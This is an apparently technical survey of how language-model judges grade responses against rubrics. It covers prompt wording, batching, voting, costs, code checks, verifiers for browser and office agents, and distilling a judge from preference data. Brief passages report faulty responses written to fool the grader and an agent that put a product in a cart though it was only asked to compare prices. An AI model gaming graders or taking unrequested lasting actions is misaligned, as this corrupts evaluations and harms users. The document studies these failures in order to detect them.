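A judge's accuracy depends on both the model and how the developer uses it. When Peng and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt for RuVerBench's coding logs, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points of balanced accuracy and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Besides wording the prompt, a developer has to decide what the judge reads, which answers it may give, how many criteria go into one call and whether to repeat the call.

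### What the judge reads

*Rubricon*, a pipeline that writes rubrics automatically, gives its verifier only the response and one criterion. It leaves out the task prompt, on the assumption that every criterion is self-contained. The verifier's instructions are a few lines long and require a one-word answer, "YES" or "NO".

Some criteria break this assumption. For a question about a friend's allergic reaction to peanuts, the same pipeline at one stage added a criterion against inventing details "that were not given in the prompt". A judge that hasn't read the prompt can't tell which details were given. The seventh criterion of the hiking rubric has the same problem, because it refers to an earlier turn. Peng and colleagues include the question with each research report and the tool descriptions with each coding log. The prompt is usually short compared with the response, so leaving it out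 saves little and makes sense only if someone has checked that the criteria can stand alone.

The prompt can also include graded examples. In a test of Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers, first without examples and then with five. They balanced the examples between "met" and "not met" so that the judge would not infer that one verdict was more common. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, as 54 wrong verdicts became correct and 32 correct ones became wrong. Many of the verdicts share a student answer with others, so the gain is less certain than it would be with 819 independent verdicts.

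A cheaper option is to put short examples in the criterion itself. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 research tasks with 2,593 expert-written criteria. Nine annotators graded reports from three research agents, and adding a few examples in brackets raised the judge's macro F1 against the annotators by 0.01 to 0.03. But when a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is close to guessing. The rewriting probably changed what the criteria required, so the judge and the annotators were no longer grading the same thing.

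### Two levels or three

Sharma and colleagues let their judges answer "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Macro F1 against the annotators, averaged over three judges and three agents, was 0.55. It rose to 0.73 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grading more discriminating.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of binary grading. The researchers merged two of the labels after the judges had answered, which removes every disagreement between those two labels and can never lower plain agreement. Guessing also earns a higher macro F1 with two equally common labels (about 0.50) than with three (about 0.33). Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, binary grading still leads, by 0.46 to 0.32.

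The third level also changed little in the benchmark's results. Partial credit raised the best agent's score from 61.5% to 67.7%, and the three agents kept the same order.

Some criteria, such as how natural a reply sounds, are matters of degree, and a yes/no verdict on them loses information. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes/no criterion and 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. On those four, it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time, so ordered levels are usable where an error of one level does little harm.

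### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

Pan and colleagues tested granularity most directly, running two judges on a sample of RubricEval. The judges graded either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once, and either explained each verdict before giving it or answered immediately. The table gives balanced accuracy for each of the four setups.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
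| One criterion, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| One criterion, without reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Whole rubric, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Whole rubric, without reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |

With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 11.7 points higher when it judged one criterion at a time than when it judged the whole rubric at once. That gap is probably inflated, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges whose single-criterion verdicts became the EASY labels. Its score of 95.7 on EASY items when judging single criteria with reasoning therefore partly measures how often it repeats its own earlier verdict.

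Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the labelling, has a gap of 7.5 points. Even this may be too high for ordinary criteria, since the items had caused trouble in whole-rubric grading. On the HARD subset, the gap with reasoning shrinks to about five points for Qwen2.5-32B and four for GPT-4.1. For HARD criteria that came from system prompts (standing instructions to the model), both judges did better with the whole rubric.

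Grading one criterion at a time, with reasoning, also brought different judges' scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 score the same responses from a small model. When the judges graded the whole rubric at once without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%, so the choice of judge alone could change a benchmark result by 25 points. When they graded one criterion at a time with reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

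Reasoning added seven to nine points in every comparison in the table. Neither judge reasons before answering unless the prompt asks for it. Most current models reason by default, and the developer chooses how much. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence that reasoning helps these models as mixed. *Rubricon* ran GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort with one-word answers. It agreed with experts (kappa 0.58) as well as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and slightly better than the larger GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both 0.56). This doesn't show what more reasoning effort would have added.

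Batching is much riskier when the material is long. Peng and colleagues tested it by putting several criteria into each call on a fixed fifth of RuVerBench, about 320 items from research reports and 170 from coding logs. The table shows how balanced accuracy changed for four of their six judges, compared with one criterion per call.

| | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 4 per call | Logs, 2 per call | Logs, 4 per call | Logs, 5 per call |
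|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

On the reports, the losses are mostly small, although these judges lose between 2.6 and 6.5 points when given three criteria per call. On the logs, some of them come close to guessing when given four or five. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the scattered evidence in the logs, since a batched call requires several decisions about the same long text.

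The individual figures for the logs are imprecise because only about 30 of the 170 log items are unmet. The overall score averages four categories, and two of them contain only three or four unmet items each, so one changed verdict in either can move the overall score by three or four points. Sampling error could explain the ranking of the judges in the table, but not losses of 20 or 30 points in every judge.

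Whole-rubric grading reduced accuracy more on RubricEval's chat responses than on research reports, even though the chat responses are short. Part of the difference comes from how Pan and colleagues selected the items, and the older judges may explain the rest. Results on the RuVerBench reports are probably a better guide to how a recent reasoning model would grade a text of a few thousand tokens.

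### Strict or flexible wording

Peng and colleagues also tried two additions to their standard prompt. The strict version tells the judge to accept a criterion only if the response satisfies it explicitly and completely, and to reject anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version tells it to accept equivalent wording. These are the changes in balanced accuracy on the same fifth of the benchmark:

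| | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Logs, flexible | Logs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The table lists the six judges from strongest to weakest on coding logs, and Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The last two rows support this, but the strongest judge's score also moved by nine points, in the other direction. Another explanation is that the effect depends on how strict the judge already is. A strict instruction should help a judge that accepts too much and hurt one that is already balanced or strict. The overall scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. A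 developer can test the second by measuring the judge's true positive and true negative rates on a labelled sample before changing the prompt.

Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt on the coding logs had a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 1.08 points, so the large changes in the table are not random variation between runs, but they may be specific to the 30 or so unmet items. A developer who picks the best of several wordings on a sample this small should confirm the choice on fresh labels.

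Rewording the prompt without changing the grading standard seems to matter much less. *Rubricon* tested its short prompt and the one published with ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, against that benchmark's expert verdicts. Across four judges, kappa changed by between −0.002 and +0.032.

### Repeated votes

A judge may give different verdicts when it grades the same criterion twice. Taking the majority of several runs removes some of this variation. If *p* is the probability that one run gives the right verdict on a particular criterion, and the runs are independent, then the majority of *k* runs (with *k* odd) is right with probability

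P(*k*) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*.

With *p* = 0.8, this gives 0.90 for three votes, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for nine. With *p* = 0.3, it gives 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

Peng and colleagues found that voting added at most 1.2 points of balanced accuracy on the research reports. It helped more on the coding logs, where most of the gain came with the first three votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes, 4.3 with five and 4.0 with nine, while Kimi K2.6 gained 2.3, 3.0 and 2.7.

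gpt-oss-120b got worse on the logs, with a gain of 0.6 points from three votes turning into a loss of 3.6 with nine. In nine runs, it was usually right on 80.2% of the criteria and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. On the criteria it usually got wrong, a single vote was still right 10.5% of the time, while a majority of five was right only 4.4% of the time. More votes removed the lucky verdicts.

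*Rubricon* shows that a model's verdicts can be much more consistent than they are correct. Over eight runs, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.94. Its kappa with the experts was 0.58, which corresponds to roughly 79% agreement. Voting could change verdicts only on the few criteria where the runs differ, so most of the disagreement with the experts would remain.

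Judge errors may not explain all of that disagreement. People without expert training regraded the responses on 367 of the criteria and matched the experts 64.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 mini. Either the criteria are hard to apply without professional knowledge, or the expert labels contain errors, or both.

A panel of different models can correct an error that one judge makes every time, provided the others don't share it. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports, the two agreed on only 78.5% of criteria. The voting rule also affects how strict the panel is. Autorubric can require a "met" from a majority of judges, from every judge, which makes the panel stricter than any of its members, or from just one judge, which makes it more lenient than any of them.

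### When one call does better

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend the opposite of one criterion per call. They tested five ways of grading with five models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their preferred method puts the whole rubric into one call and asks for one score. The alternatives were:

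- grading a list of items one call at a time and adding up the results;
- having a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria;
- having a model rewrite the rubric;
- searching automatically for a better prompt, using synthetic examples.

The judge's error was the average distance between its score and the experts', as a fraction of the scale. With the single call, this error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano in one test and an old Prometheus model in the other. Those judges also used a single call, so the comparison does not show how a single call compares with grading items separately.

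Dev and colleagues tested item-by-item grading on two datasets. On 48 biology answers, it had a lower error than the single call for three of the five models. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an error of 0.155 item by item and 0.263 with the single call. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single call. On 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA sequences, the single call had the lower error for all five models. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so neither method was clearly better.

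The two studies also differ in that RubricEval scores every verdict, while RAND scores only the total, in which opposite errors cancel. Suppose a response meets six of ten criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects one of them and wrongly accepts another. The total is still six, so RAND's measure records no error, although two of the ten verdicts are wrong. Grading the whole rubric in one call can therefore produce less accurate verdicts than grading each criterion separately, but an equally accurate total.

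On the other two datasets, the experts gave only overall judgments. They marked each student essay from 1 to 6 and labelled each response to a harmful request as a success or a refusal, so a model had to invent the subcriteria. Using these subcriteria raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 0.119 to 0.155, and GPT-4.1's on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.235. These results are stronger evidence against using machine-made criteria to reproduce overall marks than against judging criteria separately.

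Having a model rewrite the rubric hardly changed GPT-4.1's error on the essays but raised its error on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.436. Sharma and colleagues saw the same kind of damage when a model rewrote their criteria. A developer who has a model rewrite a rubric should check the new version against human labels before using it.

A single call is reasonable if the developer needs only an overall score. If the individual verdicts matter, the evidence favours separate calls, most strongly for long logs.

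### What ten criteria cost

The cost of these settings depends mainly on how often the judge reads the response. The table shows costs in cents per response for a rubric of ten criteria, using RuVerBench's average lengths of 7,100 tokens for a report and 49,400 for a coding log. It uses made-up prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written, and assumes that the judge writes 500 tokens for each verdict. It leaves out the instructions and criteria because they are short. The last column assumes that the provider stores the log after the first call and charges a tenth of the price when the same model reads it again.

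| Setting | Calls | Report | Log | Log, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Five criteria per call | 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Two criteria per call | 5 | 6 | 27 | 9 |
| One criterion per call | 10 | 10 | 52 | 12 |
| One per call, three votes | 30 | 29 | 156 | 27 |
| One per call, five votes | 50 | 48 | 260 | 42 |
| One per call, three different judges | 30 | 29 | 156 | 36 |

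Without storage, grading a log with ten separate calls costs seven times as much as grading it with one, so batching is tempting for logs, even though that is where it does the most damage. With storage, separate calls cost only five cents more than a single call. To get this discount, the developer has to put the response before the criterion in the prompt, so that all ten calls begin with the same text.

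Voting is a worse use of money than grading one criterion per call. On the logs, moving from five criteria per call to one recovers 20 points or more for the judges in the batching table, while three votes add about three points at best. A developer who does use three votes can skip the third call whenever the first two agree, because it can't change the majority. For a judge as consistent as GPT-5 mini was in *Rubricon*'s test, this cuts the expected number of calls for ten criteria from 30 to about 20.3 without changing any verdict.

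Small differences per response add up quickly in training. *Rubricon* trained a model on 1,204 medical prompts in eight passes, with eight responses per prompt in each pass, for a total of about 77,000 responses. Its rubrics for such prompts average 23.4 criteria. Grading all the responses would take about 77,000 calls if each call covers a whole rubric, 1.8 million with one criterion per call, and 5.4 million with three votes on each criterion.

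## Checking criteria with code, files and action logs

When a judge can't work out the verdict from what it reads, better prompts and extra votes do little to help. It needs a program if the evidence is in the response but hard to get by reading, as with a letter count. If the evidence is in a spreadsheet, a screenshot or a calendar that an agent has changed, the judge needs access to it.

### Counts, formats and forbidden words

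*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) calls a criterion *mechanical* if a program can compute the verdict from the text of the response. Criteria about word and paragraph counts, capitalisation, forbidden words, required patterns, valid file formats and arithmetic are mechanical. Criteria about relevance, tone or the quality of an argument are *semantic*, and a judge has to decide them by reading. A strict criterion can still be semantic. For example, "Recommends a specific college" is a firm requirement, but a judge has to read the response to check it.

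Many criteria have a part of each kind. The hiking rubric shows how the work might be divided.

| | Criterion | A program can check | The judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | The number of hikes | Whether each is in the Ozarks |
| 2 | Trail name as a bold, italic and underlined header | The formatting marks | Whether the header is the trail's name |
| 3 | One to three brief paragraphs | The number of paragraphs | Whether they are brief |
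| 4 | Shortest average duration first | Whether the stated durations increase | Whether those durations are right |
| 5 | Duration at the end of each section | Its position | Nothing |
| 6 | Durations as "Xhrs Xmins" | The pattern | Nothing |
| 7 | New trails in place of two earlier ones | Which names have changed, given the earlier turn | Whether the right two were replaced |

A program would have removed the doubt about the fifth gold label, where the annotator's reason did not mention the position.

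Liu and Wang built a grading system called ReVeR, whose judge can run Python. They compared it with Rubric-ARM, whose judge reads two responses side by side and picks one. In one of their cases, a user asks for a college recommendation and adds that the letter p must appear at least 15 times. Neither response names a college. Response A contains 16 p's and Response B contains 13, and the expert label is A.

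Both systems wrote essentially the same criterion about the letter p. ReVeR's judge counted with a one-line command and preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge preferred B in all six runs, three with each order of the responses. With one order it wrote that only B had enough p's, and with the other that both fell short but B came closer. It got the count wrong every time, even though it had the right criterion and the full text. The two judges also differ in their training, so this one case can't show how much programs help in general.

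Arithmetic causes similar trouble. Another response claimed that $120,000 would grow to $336,960.71 in 30 years at 3% interest, but the correct figure is $291,271.50. ReVeR's rubric required correct calculations, and its judge marked that criterion as not met.

ReVeR's judge reads the whole rubric, then writes one program for all the mechanical checks. It gets up to three program calls, each limited to three seconds, and uses the later ones mainly to repair a program that failed. When Liu and Wang collected training examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 29% of its program calls ended in an error or a timeout. If no program works, the judge must report that the result is missing, and a requirement without enough evidence counts as not met.

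A program can work correctly and still check a criterion that doesn't match the user's request. ReVeR's rubric specified the *lowercase* letter p, although the user had only asked for the letter p. This made no difference because neither response contained a capital P, but with other responses the program could have reached a wrong verdict even though its count was exact.

### Sending each criterion to code or to a judge

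ReVeR's judge decides what to check with code each time it grades a response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model that writes the rubric decides this in advance, so every response to a question gets the same kind of check. The tasks are questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. In the grader's training data, 61% of the criteria were assigned to code and the rest to a judge.

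Code can't easily find an answer in the middle of a paragraph, so a language model, the *extractor*, first copies the relevant value out of the response. A short function then compares that value with the correct answer. The researchers wrote functions for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points and boxes in an image. The function for expressions, for example, accepts 2/3 when the correct answer is stored as 4/6.

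Yu and colleagues insist that code should check a value taken from the response, not the extractor's judgement. Suppose a criterion requires the response to state correctly that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. If the extractor answered "true" and a program confirmed that "true" matches "true", the program would add nothing, because the extractor would have made the whole decision. A criterion like this should go to a judge.

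The extractor isn't given the correct answer, because it might copy that instead of looking for the answer in the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because a model that can work out the answer from the image may credit the response with that answer.

To test these precautions, the researchers had language models write 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the grader gave undeserved credit.

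| | Full method | Judge in place of code | Image visible | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 15.7 |
| Off topic | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 22.4 |

The full method did best on every kind of response, although the differences were modest. On ordinary responses, all four versions were 94.6% to 95.3% accurate, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no reason to prefer any of them.

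One of the faulty responses answered a question about which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. It described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no answer to copy, so the code gave it zero.

A code check is only as reliable as the step that extracts its input from the response. Responses written to fool the grader still earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria checked by code, compared with 13.7% of those left to the judge. The two groups contain different criteria, so these figures don't show that the judge is harder to fool, but they do show that extractors can be fooled too.

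### Grading an agent that uses a browser

An agent that shops or books on the web leaves a log of its clicks and typing, with a screenshot for each step. Judges already do worse on RuVerBench's coding logs than on its research reports, and in a browser session much of the evidence is in pictures. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system for this material called the Universal Verifier. It works in six steps:

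1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the log.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the system keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion.
3. A model notes what those screenshots show and decides which conditional criteria apply.
4. A model grades the rubric from the agent's recorded actions, then again with the screenshots. A difference may mean that the agent claimed something that never appeared on the screen.
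5. A model looks for lasting actions that the user did not request. One agent, asked only to compare shipping costs, put the product in the shopping cart.
6. A model decides whether the user's goal was achieved.

The system returns a *process score*, the share of available points that the agent earned, and a yes/no *outcome*. The two can differ, for example when a login wall blocks an agent that did everything right and reported the problem. The agent then gets full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure.

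Choosing screenshots for each criterion avoids two problems in earlier verifiers. Some gave the model all the screenshots at once, which makes the important one hard to find, and others gave it only the last few, which may not include it. But choosing screenshots this way takes many calls. One session with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

An early version wrote the rubric and graded the session in a single call. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent was sure to satisfy, or criteria that described what the agent had done instead of what the task required. Writing the rubric first prevents this, but the rubric can still have other flaws.

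A *phantom criterion* is a requirement that the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by one of the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, the same work earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

Another flaw is counting one error several times. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. The Universal Verifier takes points off for the choice but not for the net worth, which was correct for Timberlake. Its separate outcome verdict is still a failure, because the user got the wrong answer. Without that verdict, this scoring would be too generous.

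Conditional criteria cover requirements that may turn out not to apply. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a statement that no such flight existed. The rubric had 13 points, 4 of them for the price. If there had been no such flight, an agent that did everything else correctly would have scored 9/13 (0.69) with the price criterion included and 9/9 without it. The pass mark for the process score is 0.8, so excluding the criterion can decide whether the agent passes.

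The same rule would have improved ReVeR's rubric for the college question. One criterion required any factual claims about the recommended college to be accurate, and both responses got the point even though neither recommended a college.

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier verifiers that use no rubric, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The *false positive rate* is the percentage of failed sessions that a verifier labels as successful. The other columns give the percentage of successful sessions that the verifier labels as failures.

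| | False positives, internal set | Missed successes, internal set | False positives, outside set | Missed successes, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed session, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. Giving the older verifiers the same model closes much of the gap in false positives on the internal set, but they then reject more successful sessions.

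The internal results are probably too favourable, because the developers used those 140 sessions to improve the system. Hired annotators labelled the 106 sessions in the outside set, but they could revise their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, and the table uses the final labels. Of the 34 outcome judgements they changed, 33 moved towards the verifier's. Some of these changes corrected oversights. For example, one annotator had approved an agent's choice of a used Porsche as the cheapest, although a cheaper one was visible in the results.

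Against the labels that annotators gave before they saw the verifier's verdict, the false positive rate is still only 5%. But the verifier misses 62% of the successes, and its kappa falls from 0.63 to 0.39, below the 0.57 between two annotators who had not seen the verdict. Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another therefore depends on labels that the verifier had influenced.

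Over 32 versions of the system, kappa on the internal set rose from near zero to about 0.7. The developers attribute roughly half of this gain to better rubrics alone, but they call the estimate anecdotal and did not test it by removing the rubric changes from the finished system. To test which model should write the rubric, they had six other models grade with GPT-5.2's rubrics instead of their own, and kappa changed by between −0.02 and +0.07. Repeated runs with identical prompts varied between 0.64 and 0.71, so most of those changes could be chance. If rubrics did produce half of the gain, the rules for writing them probably mattered more than which model wrote them.

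### Spreadsheets, presentations and sent messages

Agents doing office work produce files that a judge may not be able to read as plain text. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) published a test set of 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and documents. Two bankers labelled all the criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

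The researchers first used the criteria to work out what a verifier must be able to do. A language model read each criterion and wrote one to three short labels for the skills needed to check it. It had to quote the criterion and could not name a particular tool or file format. The researchers grouped similar labels into 80 clusters, and the model merged these into a short list of capabilities, then tagged every criterion from that list. The list had nine capabilities, but the instructions required between eight and ten, so the number itself means little.

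The table shows how common each capability is and how often four verifiers, all using Gemini 3 Flash, gave a wrong verdict. All figures are percentages except the cost of grading the 24 tasks once.

| The verifier has to | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | Autorubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 11.8 |
| Inspect layout, fonts and colours | 16.5 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
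| Compare a stated value with its source | 16.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Check that required parts are present | 13.1 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| Check labels and titles | 9.1 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Check disclosures and qualitative claims | 5.2 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 9.3 |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
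| Apply accounting conventions | 4.6 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| All criteria | 100 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Cost | | $9.81 | $46.73 | $53.25 | $80.92 |

The verifiers differ mainly in what they can inspect. Autorubric reads the agent's log but can't open the files. Archipelago extracts the contents of changed files as text and grades from the text. Agent-as-a-Judge finds and reads files in a fixed sequence of steps. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent that decides for each criterion which files to open and what code to run. It starts after the graded agent has finished and works on a copy of the files, so it can't alter the originals.

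Gandalf is slightly more accurate than Archipelago, but the difference could be due to chance. It also costs less, and that difference is too large to be chance. Autorubric does surprisingly well without opening any files, because the log records most of what the agent wrote into them. Autorubric is expensive because it sends the whole log again for every criterion. All four verifiers, including those with access to the files, have difficulty with layout and with values that run across several files.

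The ranking changed on a second set of 396 criteria about personal errands, such as whether an agent sent a message or booked an appointment. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of them, Autorubric on 7.6%, Agent-as-a-Judge on 19.8% and Archipelago on 21.8%. Archipelago marked half of the criteria that the agent had met as unmet. Dücker and colleagues suggest that its file snapshots do not capture well what the agent's tools did. Autorubric cost $1.43, less than a fifth as much as Gandalf, and could read the tool calls in the log, so a complete log may be enough to check tasks like these.

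Gandalf's results call for some caution because its developers also made both test sets. However, another team independently built a similar verifier, RewardKit, which also runs as an agent inside the task's environment. With GPT-5.4 Mini on the banking tasks, RewardKit had an F1 of 0.884 for "not met", compared with Gandalf's 0.883, and cost about a quarter less. Their shared approach seems to matter more than the details of either system.

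Gandalf also stays accurate when it grades many criteria at once. With about 50 criteria in one session, its F1 was 0.862. Grading 16 per session raised F1 to 0.880 but cost two and a half times as much, and grading four per session gave 0.870 at seven times the cost. By contrast, judges on RuVerBench's coding logs lost 20 points or more with five criteria per call, probably because they had to answer everything from one reading of the log, while Gandalf can return to the files for each criterion.

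Neither written guidance on banking conventions nor tools for looking up market data and company filings made a measurable difference to F1, though the guidance did make Gandalf slightly stricter. Gandalf could open the agent's files in every version of this test, so the test did not measure whether file access helps. Many of the criteria already state the expected value, so there is less need to look it up.

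The model inside the verifier had a larger effect on strictness. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gandalf gave about 92 fewer false "met" verdicts per pass and 155 more false "not met" verdicts, but its F1 hardly changed.

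## Training a verifier on traces filtered by preference labels

Training a judge requires many thousands of correct verdicts, which people produce slowly. RuVerBench's 2,458 labels took about 500 person-hours. Preference labels are much easier to find. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million preference pairs.

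But a preference label doesn't score individual responses or give verdicts on individual criteria, as Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RUBRIC-ARROW*. A judge with a rubric of five criteria has to give ten verdicts on a pair of responses, while the label records only which response was preferred.

One solution is to have a strong language model write the verdicts, then use the preference label to decide which to keep. Liu and Wang used this method to build the training data for ReVeR, their judge that can run Python, and published it in October 2026.

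### From a preference pair to training examples

ReVeR consists of two small models, a *generator* that writes the rubric and a judge that applies it. Both start as Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They learn by *distillation*, which means imitating the output of a stronger *teacher* model, in this case DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each preference pair goes through five steps.

1. The teacher reads the instruction alone, reasons about what the user wants, and writes a rubric. It marks each criterion as a *hard rule*, which a response either meets or doesn't, or a *principle*, which a response can meet to some degree.
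2. The teacher judges the preferred response in one session and the rejected response in another, using the same rubric. It gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100, and it can run one program per response.
3. A formula turns each set of verdicts into a score.
4. Liu and Wang keep the pair only if all the outputs are well formed and the preferred response has the higher score.
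5. Each kept pair provides one training example for the generator (the teacher's reasoning and rubric) and two for the judge (the verification trace for each response).

With *H* as the set of hard rules, *P* as the set of principles, |*P*| as the number of principles and *s* as the grade on each criterion, the score is

*S* = Σ*s*ᵢ (over *H*) + Σ*s*ⱼ (over *P*) / (101 × |*P*|).

The second term can't exceed 100/101, so it is worth less than one hard rule. A response that meets more hard rules scores higher whatever its principle grades are, and those grades only affect the ranking of responses that meet the same number of hard rules. If the formula divided by 100 instead, perfect principle grades would be worth as much as one more hard rule.

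In the $120,000 savings question from the previous section, for example, the user gives no interest rate. The preferred response asks for it, while the rejected one assumes 3% and gets the arithmetic wrong. ReVeR's rubric has two hard rules, which require the response to ask for the missing information or state its assumptions, and any calculation to be correct. Its two principles concern how well the response explains its assumptions and the method behind any projected amount.

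| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for information or states assumptions | 1 | 1 |
| Calculations are correct | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two principle grades | about 200 | about 110 |
| Score | 2 + 200/202 = 2.99 | 1 + 110/202 = 1.54 |

The scores and the hard-rule verdict on the arithmetic are published, and the other entries follow from the formula. The trained judge produced the scores, but a training pair with the same scores would pass the same test. The preferred response makes no assumptions and projects no amount, so neither principle really applies to it, yet it gets almost full marks for both. These marks don't affect the ranking, because the hard rules already determine it.

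Liu and Wang started with 41,388 pairs, of which 30,310 (73.2%) passed the filter. Among the 11,078 rejected pairs, 74.2% had the scores in the wrong order, 19.5% were ties, and 6.3% had invalid output. The teacher had only one attempt at each pair, so 73.2% is also its preference accuracy on the training data.

The kept rubrics average 4.9 criteria, so the 60,620 responses have about 297,000 verdicts in total. At RuVerBench's rate of about $10 per label, that many human verdicts would cost roughly $3 million, although chat responses take less time to grade than long reports.

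The pass rate for the five source datasets ranged from 67.9% on HelpSteer3, which people labelled, to 83.1% on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. The teacher's judgments may be closer to another model's than to people's, or the UltraFeedback pairs may be easier.

### Why the teacher doesn't see the label

Liu and Wang call their method *label-blind* because the teacher writes each rubric and verdict without access to the preference label or the competing response. Their first reason for this is that a student can reproduce the teacher's work only if it has the same information. Once trained, the generator has to write a rubric from the instruction alone. If the teacher had been given both responses, its reasoning could depend on details that the student will never have, and the student would learn to guess at them.

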